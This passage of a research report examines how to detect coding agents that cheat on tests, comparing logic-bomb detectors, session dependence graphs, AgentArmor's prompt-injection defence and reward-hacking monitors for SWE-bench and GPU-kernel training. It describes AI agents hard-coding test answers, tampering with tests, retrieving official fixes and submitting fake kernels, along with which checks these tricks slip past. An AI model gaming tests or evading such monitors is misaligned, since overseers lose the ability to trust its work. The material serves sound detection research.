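Catching all 100 cheats would raise the share of correct flags only from 15% to 17%. The rate of cheating matters much more. If agents cheated in 10% of submissions, two-thirds of the original monitor's flags would be correct. The same monitor could therefore work well on a model that cheats often but be nearly useless on one that cheats in under 1% of runs, as the best current models do.

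### Hidden triggers in mobile apps

Security researchers have already tried a similar search on phone apps, looking for logic bombs, which are malicious code that runs only under narrow conditions. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a navigation app for soldiers that starts suggesting longer routes after a fixed date. This resembles the special case for 7, because a comparison with a constant decides what the program does.

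TriggerScope analyses an app without running it. It finds conditions that involve the time, the phone's location or incoming text messages, and keeps those that are suspiciously narrow, such as a comparison with a fixed date. It then checks whether each condition controls a sensitive operation, for example connecting to the internet. Each step reduced the number of false alarms on 9,313 apps presumed honest:

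| Steps applied | Honest apps flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find relevant conditions | 1,386 | 14.88% |
| Keep only narrow conditions | 462 | 4.96% |
| Require control of a sensitive operation | 117 | 1.26% |
| Apply the final filters | 35 | 0.38% |

TriggerScope also found a trigger in all 14 malicious apps, but the set is small, and an outside team wrote 11 of them for a research exercise. The researchers checked the 35 flagged apps by hand and found a real trigger in every one. Most of the triggers were harmless, such as expiry dates or a greeting that appeared when the user reached Yamagata Station in Japan. The researchers counted all 35 apps as false alarms, including two that had something like a backdoor.

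Fratantonio and colleagues also ran FlowDroid, a taint-tracking tool that looks for privacy leaks. It flagged 69.23% of the honest apps and missed two of the nine malicious ones it could analyse. FlowDroid wasn't designed to find logic bombs, so the comparison is unfair, but the result suggests that a suspicious data flow is weak evidence by itself and that TriggerScope flagged few honest apps because it examined the conditions.

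A later study did not reproduce that low rate. TriggerScope's code was not public, so Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, reimplemented it as TSOpen from the published description. They ran TSOpen on 508,122 apps, and it finished analysing 405,810. The false-alarm rate was 17.2%, even assuming that every app flagged by both TSOpen and at least one antivirus program was malicious. TSOpen also flagged 3,099 (27.3%) of 11,338 honest apps chosen in the same way as TriggerScope's.

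Samhi and Bartel then changed one setting after another to see what could explain the difference. The age of the apps and the time limit made little difference. Restricting what the tool looked at mattered much more:

| Setting | Honest apps flagged, of 11,338 | What the tool no longer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,099 (27.3%) | |
| Ignore well-known libraries | 1,701 (15.0%) | Triggers in those libraries |
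| Ignore conditions whose values the tool can't work out | 381 (3.4%) | Triggers that depend on such values |
| Check only the app's own package | 31 (0.3%) | All other code, which is over 93% of some apps |

The definition of a sensitive operation mattered too. TSOpen's list had 12,755 methods, including ones that put text on the screen or write to a log. To get near TriggerScope's rate by removing methods at random, Samhi and Bartel had to drop more than 90% of the list, and the tool then missed 70% to 95% of a set of malicious apps, up from 45.7% with the full list. Some of those apps may not contain a logic bomb, so the true miss rates could be lower.

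TriggerScope's creators saw no significant problem with the new version, so the gap probably comes from lists and filters that the original paper did not fully describe. A dependence pattern for test special-casing would need similar filters, and its false-alarm rate would depend just as heavily on them. If cheating were as rare as in the 1% example and the monitor caught 90% of it, about 70% of alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, compared with 5% at a rate of 17.2%.

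Unlike TSOpen, a monitor of coding agents needs to search only the code the agent added, and it can check whether a constant occurs in the tests. Neither advantage would show that the special case for 2 is honest.

Searching for triggers was more useful for showing a person where to look. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, and TSOpen's output let them find the malicious code in under two minutes on average. *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context Aware Anomaly Detection* also describes logic bombs as useful for locating malicious code within an app.

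### Where the constant came from

Supporters of tracing can reply that the 2 comes from the definition of a prime number, while the agent copied the 7 from a test file it had read into its context (the text given to the language model as input). A data-flow graph of the function can't show this difference, but a graph of the agent's whole session might.

A tool could build the missing edge from the session's record:

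1. Record everything the agent reads from test files, along with the output of every test run, since an error message can reveal an expected answer too.
2. Extract the inputs and expected answers from that text.
3. Extract the constants in each later edit to the solution.
4. Draw an edge from a read to an edit if the same value occurs in both.
5. Remove the edge if the value also occurs in the task description or in code that existed before the session.

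Consider this session:

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the task description |
| 2 | Writes `is_prime`, with the special case for 2 |
| 3 | Runs the tests and sees that the one for 7 fails |
| 4 | Opens the test file and finds `assert not is_prime(7)` |
| 5 | Adds `if x == 7: return False` |

The tool draws edges from steps 3 and 4 to step 5 because all three contain 7. It draws no edge for the special case for 2, because the agent wrote that line before seeing any test. In this example, we can distinguish the honest line from the cheat by where the constant came from.

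But if the agent opens the test file before writing anything, as a careful programmer might, both constants, 2 and 7, appear in the tests and then in the code. Both get an edge, unless the task description mentions 2. Matching each input together with its expected answer doesn't distinguish them, because the tests pair 2 with `True` and 7 with `False`.

### Dependence graphs of agent sessions

Two systems already build graphs of this kind, though neither looks for test cheating. The first, Zhao's GRADE, graphs an agent's run. When a coding agent opens or edits a file, GRADE links that step to the most recent earlier step that used the same file. For one set of customer-service sessions, it links a step that uses an identifier, such as an order number, to the latest earlier step that produced it. This is similar to matching a constant in an edit with the same constant in a test.

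Zhao tested whether these edges help predict which sessions fail. A simple model predicted failure from the size of the session (the number of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents). Adding four summaries of the dependence graph improved the predictions on three of six datasets.

Zhao tested whether the edges themselves were responsible by comparing the real graphs with altered ones, in which each step had the same number of dependences but on different earlier steps. The real graphs predicted failure no better than the altered ones, with an average difference in ROC-AUC of −0.0003. ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks failures above successes, and guessing scores 0.5.

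The test was limited because two of the four summaries depend only on how many dependences each step has, so they could not differ between the real and counterfeit graphs. It also looked at failure in general rather than cheating. Searching for one specific edge, from an expected answer to a line of code, might still work. But a session graph's overall shape seems unlikely to reveal much about cheating if it predicts failure no better than a counterfeit graph does.

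Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the second system, AgentArmor, to stop prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It turns the session into a control-flow graph, a data-flow graph and a combined dependence graph. The nodes include the user's request, each tool the agent calls, the arguments it passes and the results it gets back. A separate list describes effects that the record doesn't show, for instance that cloning a repository creates a folder.

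Most of the important edges pass through the agent's model, so AgentArmor uses another language model to infer them. It gives that model the earlier prompts and results, along with the agent's reasoning, and has it judge which of them led to the new action. AgentArmor then labels each piece of data by trust level and blocks actions that untrusted data has influenced. A monitor for test cheating could treat expected answers as untrusted in the same way.

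With GPT-4o, AgentArmor caught 93% of attacks and wrongly blocked 2% of harmless cases. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, it caught 85% and wrongly blocked 8%. If the GPT-4o figures held for test cheating, and agents cheated in 1% of sessions, about a third of the flagged sessions would involve cheating.

AgentArmor's main failures came when the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a file. In one case, an attacker had added a command to a landlord's notices, which the user had asked the agent to read and follow exactly. Treating such files as trusted makes AgentArmor miss attacks, but treating them as untrusted makes it block more honest work. Coding agents are in this position all the time, because a user who asks an agent to make the tests pass is asking it to act on what the test files contain.

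### Why the edge is only inferred

A statement in ordinary code shows which values it uses, but the record of a language model's session shows only that the model read the test file before it made the edit. Anything in the model's context could have influenced what it wrote. In GRADE, an edge from the read to the edit rests on an assumption. The weakest assumption is that each step used every earlier step, and Zhao found that a graph built this way gives no information beyond the length of the session.

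A matching value makes the data-flow edge more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the model could have produced the value without reading it, as with the fact that 2 is prime. The absence of a match also proves little, because the agent could write 7 as `3 + 4`, or reproduce an answer from its training without opening any file.

An investigator could get stronger evidence by restarting the session just before the agent opened the test file, changing the test to reject 11 instead of 7, and letting the agent continue. If the special case changed to 11 in most of several attempts, the test was its source. This requires several extra runs for each suspicion and a copy of the environment from the restart point, so it suits a second check better than routine monitoring.

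Even a proven edge from a test to the code would not prove cheating. Tests often contain requirements that are missing from the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message. An honest agent has to copy that wording from the test.

### What agents do with tests and other sources

*The Verification Horizon*, published by Alibaba's Qwen team in June 2026, describes an automated review of a Qwen-Turbo model's training sessions. The review searched for seven suspicious behaviours that could let an agent pass without solving the task. Of all the sessions, 60.0% passed.

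| Behaviour | Share of sessions | Pass rate in those sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test setup or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix on outside sites | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an actual solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
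| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The two behaviours closest to the dependence patterns, fitting code to visible tests and changing tests, were correlated with lower pass rates. This doesn't show that they reduce an agent's chances of passing, since agents may try them mainly when a task is going badly, and Gui found that attempts to recover the answer were concentrated on the hardest problems. All the correlations were weak, the largest being −0.113.

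The categories are also broad enough to include honest work. The paper's example of changing tests is an agent that created a new file in Django's test folder to reproduce a bug. The agent's instructions said it did not have to modify the tests, and it altered none of the existing ones. The largest category contains 30% of sessions, and a monitor that treated them all as cheating would probably flag many honest agents.

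Retrieving a solution was most clearly linked to success, and it is also the easiest behavior to judge by where the agent got its information. An agent has many good reasons to open a test but few to download the official fix for the bug it is supposed to repair. The Qwen team therefore built a monitor that logs commands, network requests, version-history searches and the files the agent opens or edits, then looks for patterns such as opening the original fix or searching for its commit. During training, a match reduces the agent's reward. After each stage, a language-model reviewer reads a sample of sessions and adds any new tricks it finds to the list of patterns.

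On three versions of SWE-bench, the model trained without the monitor passed while triggering it in 28.57% of sessions, compared with 0.56% for the model trained with it. Passes that did not trigger the monitor rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so some of the original passes had probably depended on shortcuts.

However, the same monitor both trained the model and measured the result, so the model may have learned to avoid the listed patterns instead of giving up shortcuts. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor. The monitor penalizes access to a forbidden source without tracing whether information from it reached the code. This works only when honest agents don't need that source.

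### How FrogNano judges an edit

*FrogNano* gives the most detailed published rules for separating tampering from honest work. Its detector first uses simple rules to search each session for signs such as edits to test files or commands that read the version history. A language model then judges the flagged sessions. The model is told that most of them are innocent and that a false accusation is worse than no verdict.

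The first stage flagged 546 of 2,499 sessions, and the judge confirmed 31 of them (5.7%) as attempts to cheat. The paper also gives higher figures for confirmed attempts, 2.5% and 3.07% of sessions, but even at 3.07%, more than four in five flags would be false. The rules were deliberately broad because a second stage would follow, so it was reasonable to use a weak signal here, though it would be a poor basis for punishing an agent directly.

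The judge's rules describe what separates each cheat from honest work that looks similar:

| Suspicious edit | Counts as cheating if | Honest version |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the test program's configuration | It changes which tests run or how assertions behave | It only makes the output more detailed |
| A rewritten assertion | It accepts behaviour that the reference solution would not produce | The reference solution makes the new assertion true |
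| A branch on a constant | It steers the reported example around the bug | The constant is correct for the problem, or the bug affects only one platform |
| Reading old versions of the code | The agent reads a fix written after the task's starting point | The agent looks for the earlier change that caused the bug |

A submitted diff can also include changes the agent didn't make. In tasks from Sphinx, about 200 of 220 submitted diffs contained identical edits to configuration files, including pytest settings. These edits were already in the container when the sessions started, so a tool that compared the files only with the official repository would have wrongly attributed them to the agents.

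A rule that looks for branches on constants cannot by itself separate cheating from honest code. In one cheat, the agent computes a matrix's determinant differently when the matrix has five or more rows, the size at which the reported failure begins. In one honest fix, the code checks whether the database is SQLite because the bug occurs only there. A data-flow graph would show a branch on a constant in both cases, but not which branch repairs the underlying fault.

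Some edits are hard to judge even with these rules. In *The Verification Horizon*, an agent working on the qutebrowser web browser planned a marker that would skip certain tests on library versions that lacked the feature being tested. This changes which tests run, so it meets FrogNano's condition for tampering, but it is also the normal way to handle an unsupported version. In FrogNano's results, about five judgements that a test had been weakened were borderline, because the agent had written an equally strict test for a genuine solution that differed from the reference.

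Three language models agreed on 93% of the verdicts, which suggests that models can apply the rules fairly consistently. But the judge had the reference solution and knew which test files the grader would replace. To judge the edited assertion, it mainly had to check whether the reference solution passed the new test. A monitor of ordinary software work has no reference solution, so it would have to decide from the user's request what the code should do.

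## Whether a dependence graph helps a language model judge code

A pattern too ambiguous for a fixed rule might still help a language model that weighs it against other evidence. A direct test would give one monitor the same cheating cases with and without a dependence graph. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Two studies come close to testing whether a dependence graph helps a language model judge code, but Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield and a transcript-reading model on different runs, and Kezendirane gave a monitor a list of changes rather than a graph. Other recent detectors use different evidence. The monitor in *hacktrace* (2026) reads the internal states that an agent computes while writing code, and the judges in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) receive a reference program, the submitted code and its measured speedup.

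The closest evidence comes from research on detecting vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. That task also requires a model to judge whether code has a problem that depends on how values flow through it, and several studies have varied how much of that flow they show the model.

### RepBench

Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026), in *Representation Matters*, built a benchmark called RepBench from 107 C and C++ functions in 30 real projects. Of the functions, 55 contain a known vulnerability and 52 are safe. For each function, they named one type of flaw and asked Alibaba's qwen3.6-plus model whether the function had it. They kept the question the same but showed the code in one of ten ways in each prompt.

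Some prompts contained source code. Others contained text versions of up to three graphs: a syntax tree, which shows how expressions and statements nest; a control-flow graph, which shows the order in which statements can run; and a dependence graph. The table leaves out responses that gave no usable answer:

| Prompt contents | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree and dependence graph | 84 of 101 | 83.2% |
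| Syntax tree and control-flow graph | 82 of 102 | 80.4% |
| Control-flow and dependence graphs | 76 of 103 | 73.8% |
| Source and all three graphs | 72 of 98 | 73.5% |
| Syntax tree | 75 of 104 | 72.1% |
| Source and syntax tree | 70 of 101 | 69.3% |
| Dependence graph | 69 of 100 | 69.0% |
| Control-flow graph | 70 of 103 | 68.0% |
| Source and dependence graph | 67 of 102 | 65.7% |
| Source | 54 of 101 | 53.5% |

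Taken together, the six kinds of graph-only prompt scored 74.4%, and the three that combined source code with graphs scored 69.4%. Every prompt with a graph scored higher than source code alone.

However, the dependence graph wasn't clearly better than the other representations. Alone, it did slightly worse than the syntax tree. Adding it to the syntax tree raised accuracy by 11 points, compared with 8 for adding the control-flow graph.

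Stoltman and colleagues attribute the poor results with source code to "context dilution", in which extra text draws the model's attention away from the relevant lines. Their main example is a safe function from FreeRDP, a remote desktop program:

```
if (Stream_GetRemainingCapacity(s) / 12 < NumberOfPipes)
    return NULL;
MsPipes = calloc(NumberOfPipes, sizeof(...));
```

The first line limits `NumberOfPipes` to prevent an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage and wraps around to a small one, so that the program reserves too little memory. The model correctly called the function safe with all six graph-only prompts, but called it vulnerable with all three prompts that combined source and graphs, because it had focused on a size calculation in another routine in the same file. Truncation did not cause the error, since these prompts were at most about half the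 maximum length.

### How much the graphs explain

The 30-point gap between source alone and the best prompt is too large to be chance. But the model was almost guessing when it saw only the source, since calling every function vulnerable would score 51.4%. Any change that helped it find the relevant lines could therefore have produced a large gain.

The evidence that adding source does harm is much weaker. Stoltman and colleagues ran each case once and did no significance tests. The difference between 74.4% and 69.4% is only about 1.6 standard errors, even if we treat the answers as independent, which they aren't because the same functions recur. The pooled gap is also larger because the graph-only group includes the successful pairs of graphs, which the researchers never tested with source added. Adding source lowered the score by 2.8 points for the syntax tree and 3.3 points for the dependence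 graph, about the size of difference that Stoltman and colleagues say to treat with caution.

More than half of the functions are integer-overflow cases, and the harm depends on them:

| Type of flaw | Functions | Source only | Graphs only | Source and graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow | 56 | 53.8% | 77.8% | 65.8% |
| Double free (releasing the same memory twice) | 23 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 76.2% |
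| Use after free (using memory already released) | 22 | 52.4% | 73.3% | 75.4% |

For double frees, adding source to the graphs helped by almost 12 points. The other two types have only six functions between them.

Each prompt could also include worked examples of the same type of flaw, but only if the whole prompt fitted within 50,000 characters. If a prompt was too long, the software dropped the examples first and then cut the code itself. It clipped 60% of the prompts with source and graphs and 44% of those with source alone, but only 11% of the graph-only prompts. Stoltman and colleagues acknowledge that losing the examples may have lowered accuracy.

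The most serious problem is that the prompts did not cover the same code. The graphs covered only the function in question, while the source in the FreeRDP case included other parts of the file. Source-only prompts averaged about 35,000 characters and graph-only prompts about 17,000, which suggests that this mismatch was common. A fair comparison would include a prompt with only the function's source.

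The graph prompts also contained a lot of source code. Each line of the text version gave a line number, a node type and a snippet of code. At most 15 dependences followed, not labeled as data or control. The most successful prompt was therefore more like an annotated listing of one function than a pure graph. RepBench is good evidence that removing irrelevant code helps this model, but much weaker evidence about the value of dependence edges.

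Even with graphs, the model would make a poor monitor. Across all ten kinds of prompt, it wrongly flagged 24% of safe functions and missed 34% of vulnerable ones. If a monitor had these error rates and 1% of submissions involved cheating, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

### Slices of source code

Slicing uses the dependence graph to choose which code the model reads, but the model still reads that code as ordinary source. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, trained two language models to work this way. The first writes a query that searches a combined syntax, control-flow and dependence graph for a suspicious path, such as one from an unchecked length to a memory operation. Software then finds the variables that interact with that path and slices backwards from them. The second model reads the slice and classifies the code as vulnerable or safe.

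In one example, slicing reduced an 85-line function to 18 lines. On average, it removed 68% of the code in a set of single functions and 91% in a set of larger samples from real projects. If a monitor could cut a repository down this much without removing the code that cheats, it would avoid much of the distraction seen in RepBench.

Lekssays and colleagues also ran the second model on the full code. The test sets are roughly balanced, so guessing would score about 0.5:

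| Test set | Accuracy on full code | Accuracy on slices |
|---|---|---|
| FormAI, C programs written by language models | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| PrimeVul, real functions | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| SVEN, real security fixes | 0.51 | 0.60 |

These gains are probably inflated, because the researchers had trained that model on slices, and full code was unfamiliar to it. A second model trained on full code would have been a fairer comparison. The headline improvement of 15% to 40% in F1 score doesn't isolate the effect of slicing, because it comes from comparing LLMxCPG, whose models have 32 billion parameters, with older detectors built on much smaller models.

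Accuracy also doesn't show whether errors are false alarms or missed vulnerabilities. On PrimeVul, LLMxCPG raised no false alarms but missed 55% of the vulnerable functions. On SVEN, it caught 95% of the vulnerable functions, but its precision (the share of alarms that are right) was only 0.56, which means it flagged about three-quarters of the safe functions.

The closest parallel to a cheat spread over several files is malicious code hidden in a Python package. In *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a graph of each package's modules, classes and functions, with edges for calls and other dependences. They trained a small neural network to recognise malicious packages from this graph, identified the parts that most influenced its decision, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the code for those parts.

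On large packages, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 90%, and the share of malicious packages it caught from 67% to 87%. On small packages, accuracy rose only from 96% to 99%. This fits the claim that tracing helps most when the evidence is a small part of a large body of code. Monitors that simply read the transcript also catch fewer cheats on multi-file tasks, which fits the same claim.

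The improvement over GPT-4o alone depended on rules that mark suspicious behaviour in each piece of code, which the network used along with the graph's structure. GPT-4o scored 90.4% over packages of all sizes by reading them directly. The guided version scored 95.6% with the rules and 88.7% without them. Some of the gain also comes from training, because the network had learned from labelled malicious packages and GPT-4o reading alone had not. A monitor for test cheating would need its own rules and labelled cases.

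### Graphs without names or literals

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) tested what a graph loses when it is reduced to its structure. They trained three small models, with 124 to 220 million parameters, to classify C and C++ functions from source code, syntax trees or control-flow graphs. One version of each graph kept the code in its nodes, and another removed every name and literal, leaving only the node types and connections.

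Source code gave the best results. CodeBERT, usually the strongest of the three models, had an F1 score of 0.73 on source code, 0.71 on complete syntax trees and 0.67 on stripped trees. The best control-flow model scored 0.68. The study didn't include dependence graphs.

This is the opposite of RepBench's ranking. One likely reason is that Grasso and colleagues' source covered a single function with the comments removed, so it contained little irrelevant text. That would suggest that RepBench's source prompts did worse because they included irrelevant code, not because they were source. Grasso and colleagues also used small models that had originally been trained on code as text, which may favour source.

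Grasso and colleagues also combined three models, one for each representation, using the complete graphs. Their rule flags a function if the source model flags it or if both graph models do. They report that this raised the F1 score from 0.73 to 0.78, but the figures don't fit the rule. The combination flags every function the source model flags, so it can't wrongly flag fewer safe functions. Yet the reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 24% of them, compared with 29% for the source model. The gain from combining representations is therefore doubtful, though this doesn't affect the comparison between complete and stripped graphs.

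### A language model as a filter

A language model can also filter a static tool's alarms after the tool has traced the data flow. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe such a filter, BugLens, in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*. They began with 251 alarms from Suture, a taint-tracking tool that looks for places where unchecked user input reaches a risky operation. Only 24 were real bugs, a precision of 0.10.

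BugLens takes each alarm through a fixed series of questions:

1. If an attacker could set this value to anything, would the operation cause harm?
2. Under what conditions does the program reach the operation?
3. Which checks does the value pass through on the way?
4. What does each check guarantee, and when can the program bypass it?
5. Can a harmful value still get through?

The model can request the definition of any function or variable it needs. With OpenAI's o3-mini, BugLens kept all 24 real bugs and reduced the false alarms from 227 to 9, raising precision to 0.72. People had earlier dismissed four of the 24 as false alarms. BugLens cost about 7 to 10 cents per alarm.

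The step-by-step questions greatly reduced the number of missed bugs. On 120 cases containing 22 real bugs, o3-mini missed 18 when simply asked whether the alarm was real, and none with the full procedure. When asked only the simple question, the model tended to assume that code containing a check was safe, without working out whether the check was effective. A judge would make a similar mistake if it accepted an agent's appeal to backward compatibility without comparing it with the task.

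The procedure didn't suit every model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed only one bug with the simple question but raised 51 false alarms. With the full procedure, it raised two false alarms but missed 13 bugs. These models are all from early 2025, and newer ones may follow long instructions more consistently.

BugLens shows that a language model can improve a static tool's results, but not that a graph improves a language model's, because Li and colleagues didn't ask the model to find the bugs without Suture. The filter also can't recover anything the static tool missed, and they traced five of its remaining false alarms to mistakes in the underlying data-flow analysis.

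Still, a filter like this could reduce false alarms, the main weakness of searching for suspicious branches. Samhi and Bartel's tool for finding hidden triggers had a false-alarm rate of 17.2%. If a language model removed the same share of false alarms as BugLens did, about 96%, that rate would fall to roughly 0.7%. If 1% of submissions cheated and the search caught 90% of them, the share of correct alarms would rise from 5% to about 57%. This assumes that the filter keeps every real cheat and can recognise honest special cases as easily as harmless kernel code, which nobody has tested.

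### Tracing as a tool the model can call

A monitor can request a graph or slice when it needs one instead of receiving it in advance. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) describes codebadger, software that lets a language model do this. Codebadger can return a backward slice from a chosen line, the origin of a variable, the paths from a source to a sink, or every place where a particular literal occurs. The model doesn't have to write the graph queries itself, which general-purpose models do badly. In the earlier LLMxCPG study, DeepSeek-V3 wrote valid queries for only 132 of 1,278 samples.

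Lekssays gave these tools to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In libtiff, an image library, the model traced a user-supplied column offset to a memory calculation in another function and found that nothing checked the offset first. It then built images that triggered the flaw, and a memory checker confirmed the overflow. The maintainers had already fixed the flaw in a newer version, apparently without publishing a security notice. In libxml2, an XML parsing library, the model used a slice to understand a reported overflow and wrote a correct fix on its first attempt.

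These examples show that a model can use the tools productively, but not that it needs them, because Lekssays didn't run the same tasks with ordinary file search. Lekssays leaves benchmark measurements to future work. The model sometimes had to write its own graph queries, and some of those failed. Building graphs for very large repositories also takes a lot of memory.

### Applying this to test cheating

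Choosing where to start a slice should be easier when detecting test cheating than when detecting vulnerabilities, because a monitor can always start from the returned value or the verdict. LLMxCPG, which detects vulnerabilities, has to start from a guess about where the flaw might be. Three security experts examined 25 of its wrong classifications and found that 40% of the queries had targeted the wrong type of flaw.

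The monitor should receive the slice as source code, because test special-casing often depends on particular values. Many vulnerabilities have a recognisable shape, such as releasing memory and then using it, and a graph can keep that shape without any names. Removing names and literals from the primality examples makes the cheat identical to honest code:

| Code | Without names and literals |
|---|---|
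| `if x == 7: return False` | if NAME equals LITERAL, return LITERAL |
| `if x == 2: return True` | if NAME equals LITERAL, return LITERAL |
| `if "PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST" in os.environ:` | if LITERAL is in NAME |
| `if "DEBUG" in os.environ:` | if LITERAL is in NAME |

Keeping the literals lets an auditor compare them with the tests, as TestJack's auditor does. Yao and colleagues also tell the auditor to check the transcript for whether the agent read the tests and then wrote matching constants, but to treat this only as supporting evidence. A slice of the code would not contain that sequence of actions.

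LLMxCPG's slices also leave out comments. This would have removed the comment that revealed o3's hidden flag in Django. But leaving them out could protect a monitor from misleading text, since *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that explanations and comments around a cheat can sway language-model judges.

A bigger difference is that many vulnerabilities are faults whatever the program is for, while test special-casing is wrong only in relation to the task the code was meant to do. A slice doesn't describe that task. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes the same limit for security tools, whose pattern rules can't detect flaws in business logic.

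A monitor would therefore need the task description and the relevant tests alongside the slice, and probably the agent's notes too. This added context makes the prompt longer, which could bring back some of the distraction that slicing removes. Letting the monitor request slices seems the most sensible compromise. For example, it could read `if settings.STRICT` in the diff and request a slice showing where that setting gets its value. But it wouldn't request a slice for a line it didn't find suspicious.

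## What happened when structural checks were used on GPU code

A GPU is a chip that does thousands of calculations at once, and a GPU kernel is a small program that runs on it, for example to multiply two matrices. Fast kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, but few programmers can write them, so developers are training language models to do it. A grader can compare a kernel's output with a reference program's and measure how long the kernel takes to run, so training rewards kernels that are correct and fast.

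The reference program usually comes from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the agent has to replace PyTorch's operations with its own kernels. The output should therefore come from the new kernels, and a monitor can be given this data-flow requirement before it examines any code. Several teams already check for this automatically.

### Makora's reachability check

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe how Makora, a company with a kernel-writing agent, trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a GPU language based on Python. A kernel that fails to compile or gives a wrong output earns nothing. With the default settings, a correct one earns:

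reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8))

The speedup is the kernel's speed relative to code from PyTorch's own compiler. A kernel that runs as fast as that code earns a reward of 0.55, and one that runs twice as fast earns 0.77. Before this training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel on its first attempt for only 43.7% of the test problems. A submission that just calls PyTorch is almost certain to be correct, and it also earns 0.55 if it runs as fast as the compiler's code. Cheating this way is therefore safer for a model that often fails to write a correct kernel.

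Tehrani and colleagues found six kinds of cheating. In one, the "identity kernel", PyTorch does the real work and a custom kernel copies the result. Filled out slightly, their example looks like this:

```
@triton.jit
def copy_kernel(src, dst): ...

def triton_copy(t):
    out = torch.empty_like(t)
    copy_kernel[grid](t, out)
    return out

class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x, h0):
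        output, _ = self.gru(x, h0)
        return triton_copy(output)
```

Makora's structural check has three steps:

1. Parse the code and list its kernels. Here there is one, `copy_kernel`.
2. Start at the entry point, `ModelNew`, and collect every name it mentions. If a name belongs to a function or class defined in the file, collect the names inside that too, and continue until nothing new appears. `ModelNew` leads to `triton_copy`, which leads to `copy_kernel`.
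3. Require at least one kernel among the collected names. If there is none, the reward is zero.

The identity kernel passes, although PyTorch's `self.gru` does all the computing. Because the check follows names rather than values, it can establish only that a kernel's name appears in the code somewhere along the way, not what the kernel contributes.

GPT-5 then judges whatever passes. Its prompt lists the known kinds of cheating and includes a label for unknown ones. The last two columns of this table are this report's own analysis, not results from Makora:

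| Cheat | What the code does | Does name reachability catch it? | What else would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline call | Calls PyTorch's operation directly | Yes, unless the code also mentions a kernel | A list of forbidden operations |
| Identity kernel | Copies PyTorch's result | No | Understanding the operation, though tracing values inside the kernel is enough for a plain copy |
| No-op kernel | Adds zeros or multiplies by ones | No | Understanding that the operation changes nothing |
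| Unused output | Runs a kernel and discards its result | No | Data dependence, because no path leads from the kernel's result to the returned value |
| Never-executed branch | Puts the kernel behind a condition that always chooses PyTorch | No | Evaluating the condition, or recording which kernels run |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it | Yes, unless the code mentions another kernel | Recording which kernels run |

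The structural stage can handle two of the six, so the language model has to find the other four. Tehrani and colleagues write that the check ensures that a kernel actually launches, but their own list includes a counterexample, the branch that never executes.

Makora reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of rejected submissions for either stage. Training raised the share of correct first attempts from 43.7% to 77.0%, and any cheats that got past both stages would be included in that gain. The judge is the same model that Makora was training, so the two may well share blind spots.

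### Kevin's banned words

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used cruder rules to train a model that writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU language. A submission earned nothing if it contained certain words:

| Banned text | Cheat it should stop | Honest code that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.nn` | Copying the PyTorch reference | Storing a model's weights in `torch.nn.Parameter` |
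| `try`, `except` | Falling back on PyTorch when the custom kernel fails | Ordinary error handling |
| `pass` | Inheriting the reference's methods through an empty class | Any other empty class |

The real program presumably makes exceptions to the rule on `torch.nn`. The prompt permits the parts of `torch.nn` that store and initialise weights, and the honest kernel that the paper highlights uses them. Read literally, the rule would give zero to that kernel, which ended up 1.93 times as fast as the reference. Baronio and colleagues report no false-alarm rate either.

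The ban is crude, but it catches something Makora's check would miss. On tasks that chain several operations, the model wrote kernels for the easy ones, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the compute-intensive convolution to PyTorch. A search by name would find a kernel in this code, and a data-dependence check would also pass it because the kernel's result flows into the output. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving a score of zero to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

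They also found a loophole that the submitted code's dependences don't reveal. KernelBench, the benchmark of 250 kernel problems that most of this research uses, ran the reference program first, so the submitted kernel could receive the same piece of GPU memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. In that case, a kernel that computed only part of the output would pass. Data flows from the grader's answer to the agent's, but the agent's code contains only a request for an empty array. Baronio and colleagues closed the loophole by running the submission before the reference.

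### Following values and recording runs

Later checks come closer to tracing data. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes one for Huawei's Ascend chips that follows calls through helper functions, as Makora's does, and then inspects the kernel itself. The check treats a kernel as a placeholder if the kernel calls none of Triton's computing functions and stores only values it has loaded and not changed. This data-flow rule matches the identity kernel exactly, but adding zero to the value before storing it would get around the rule.

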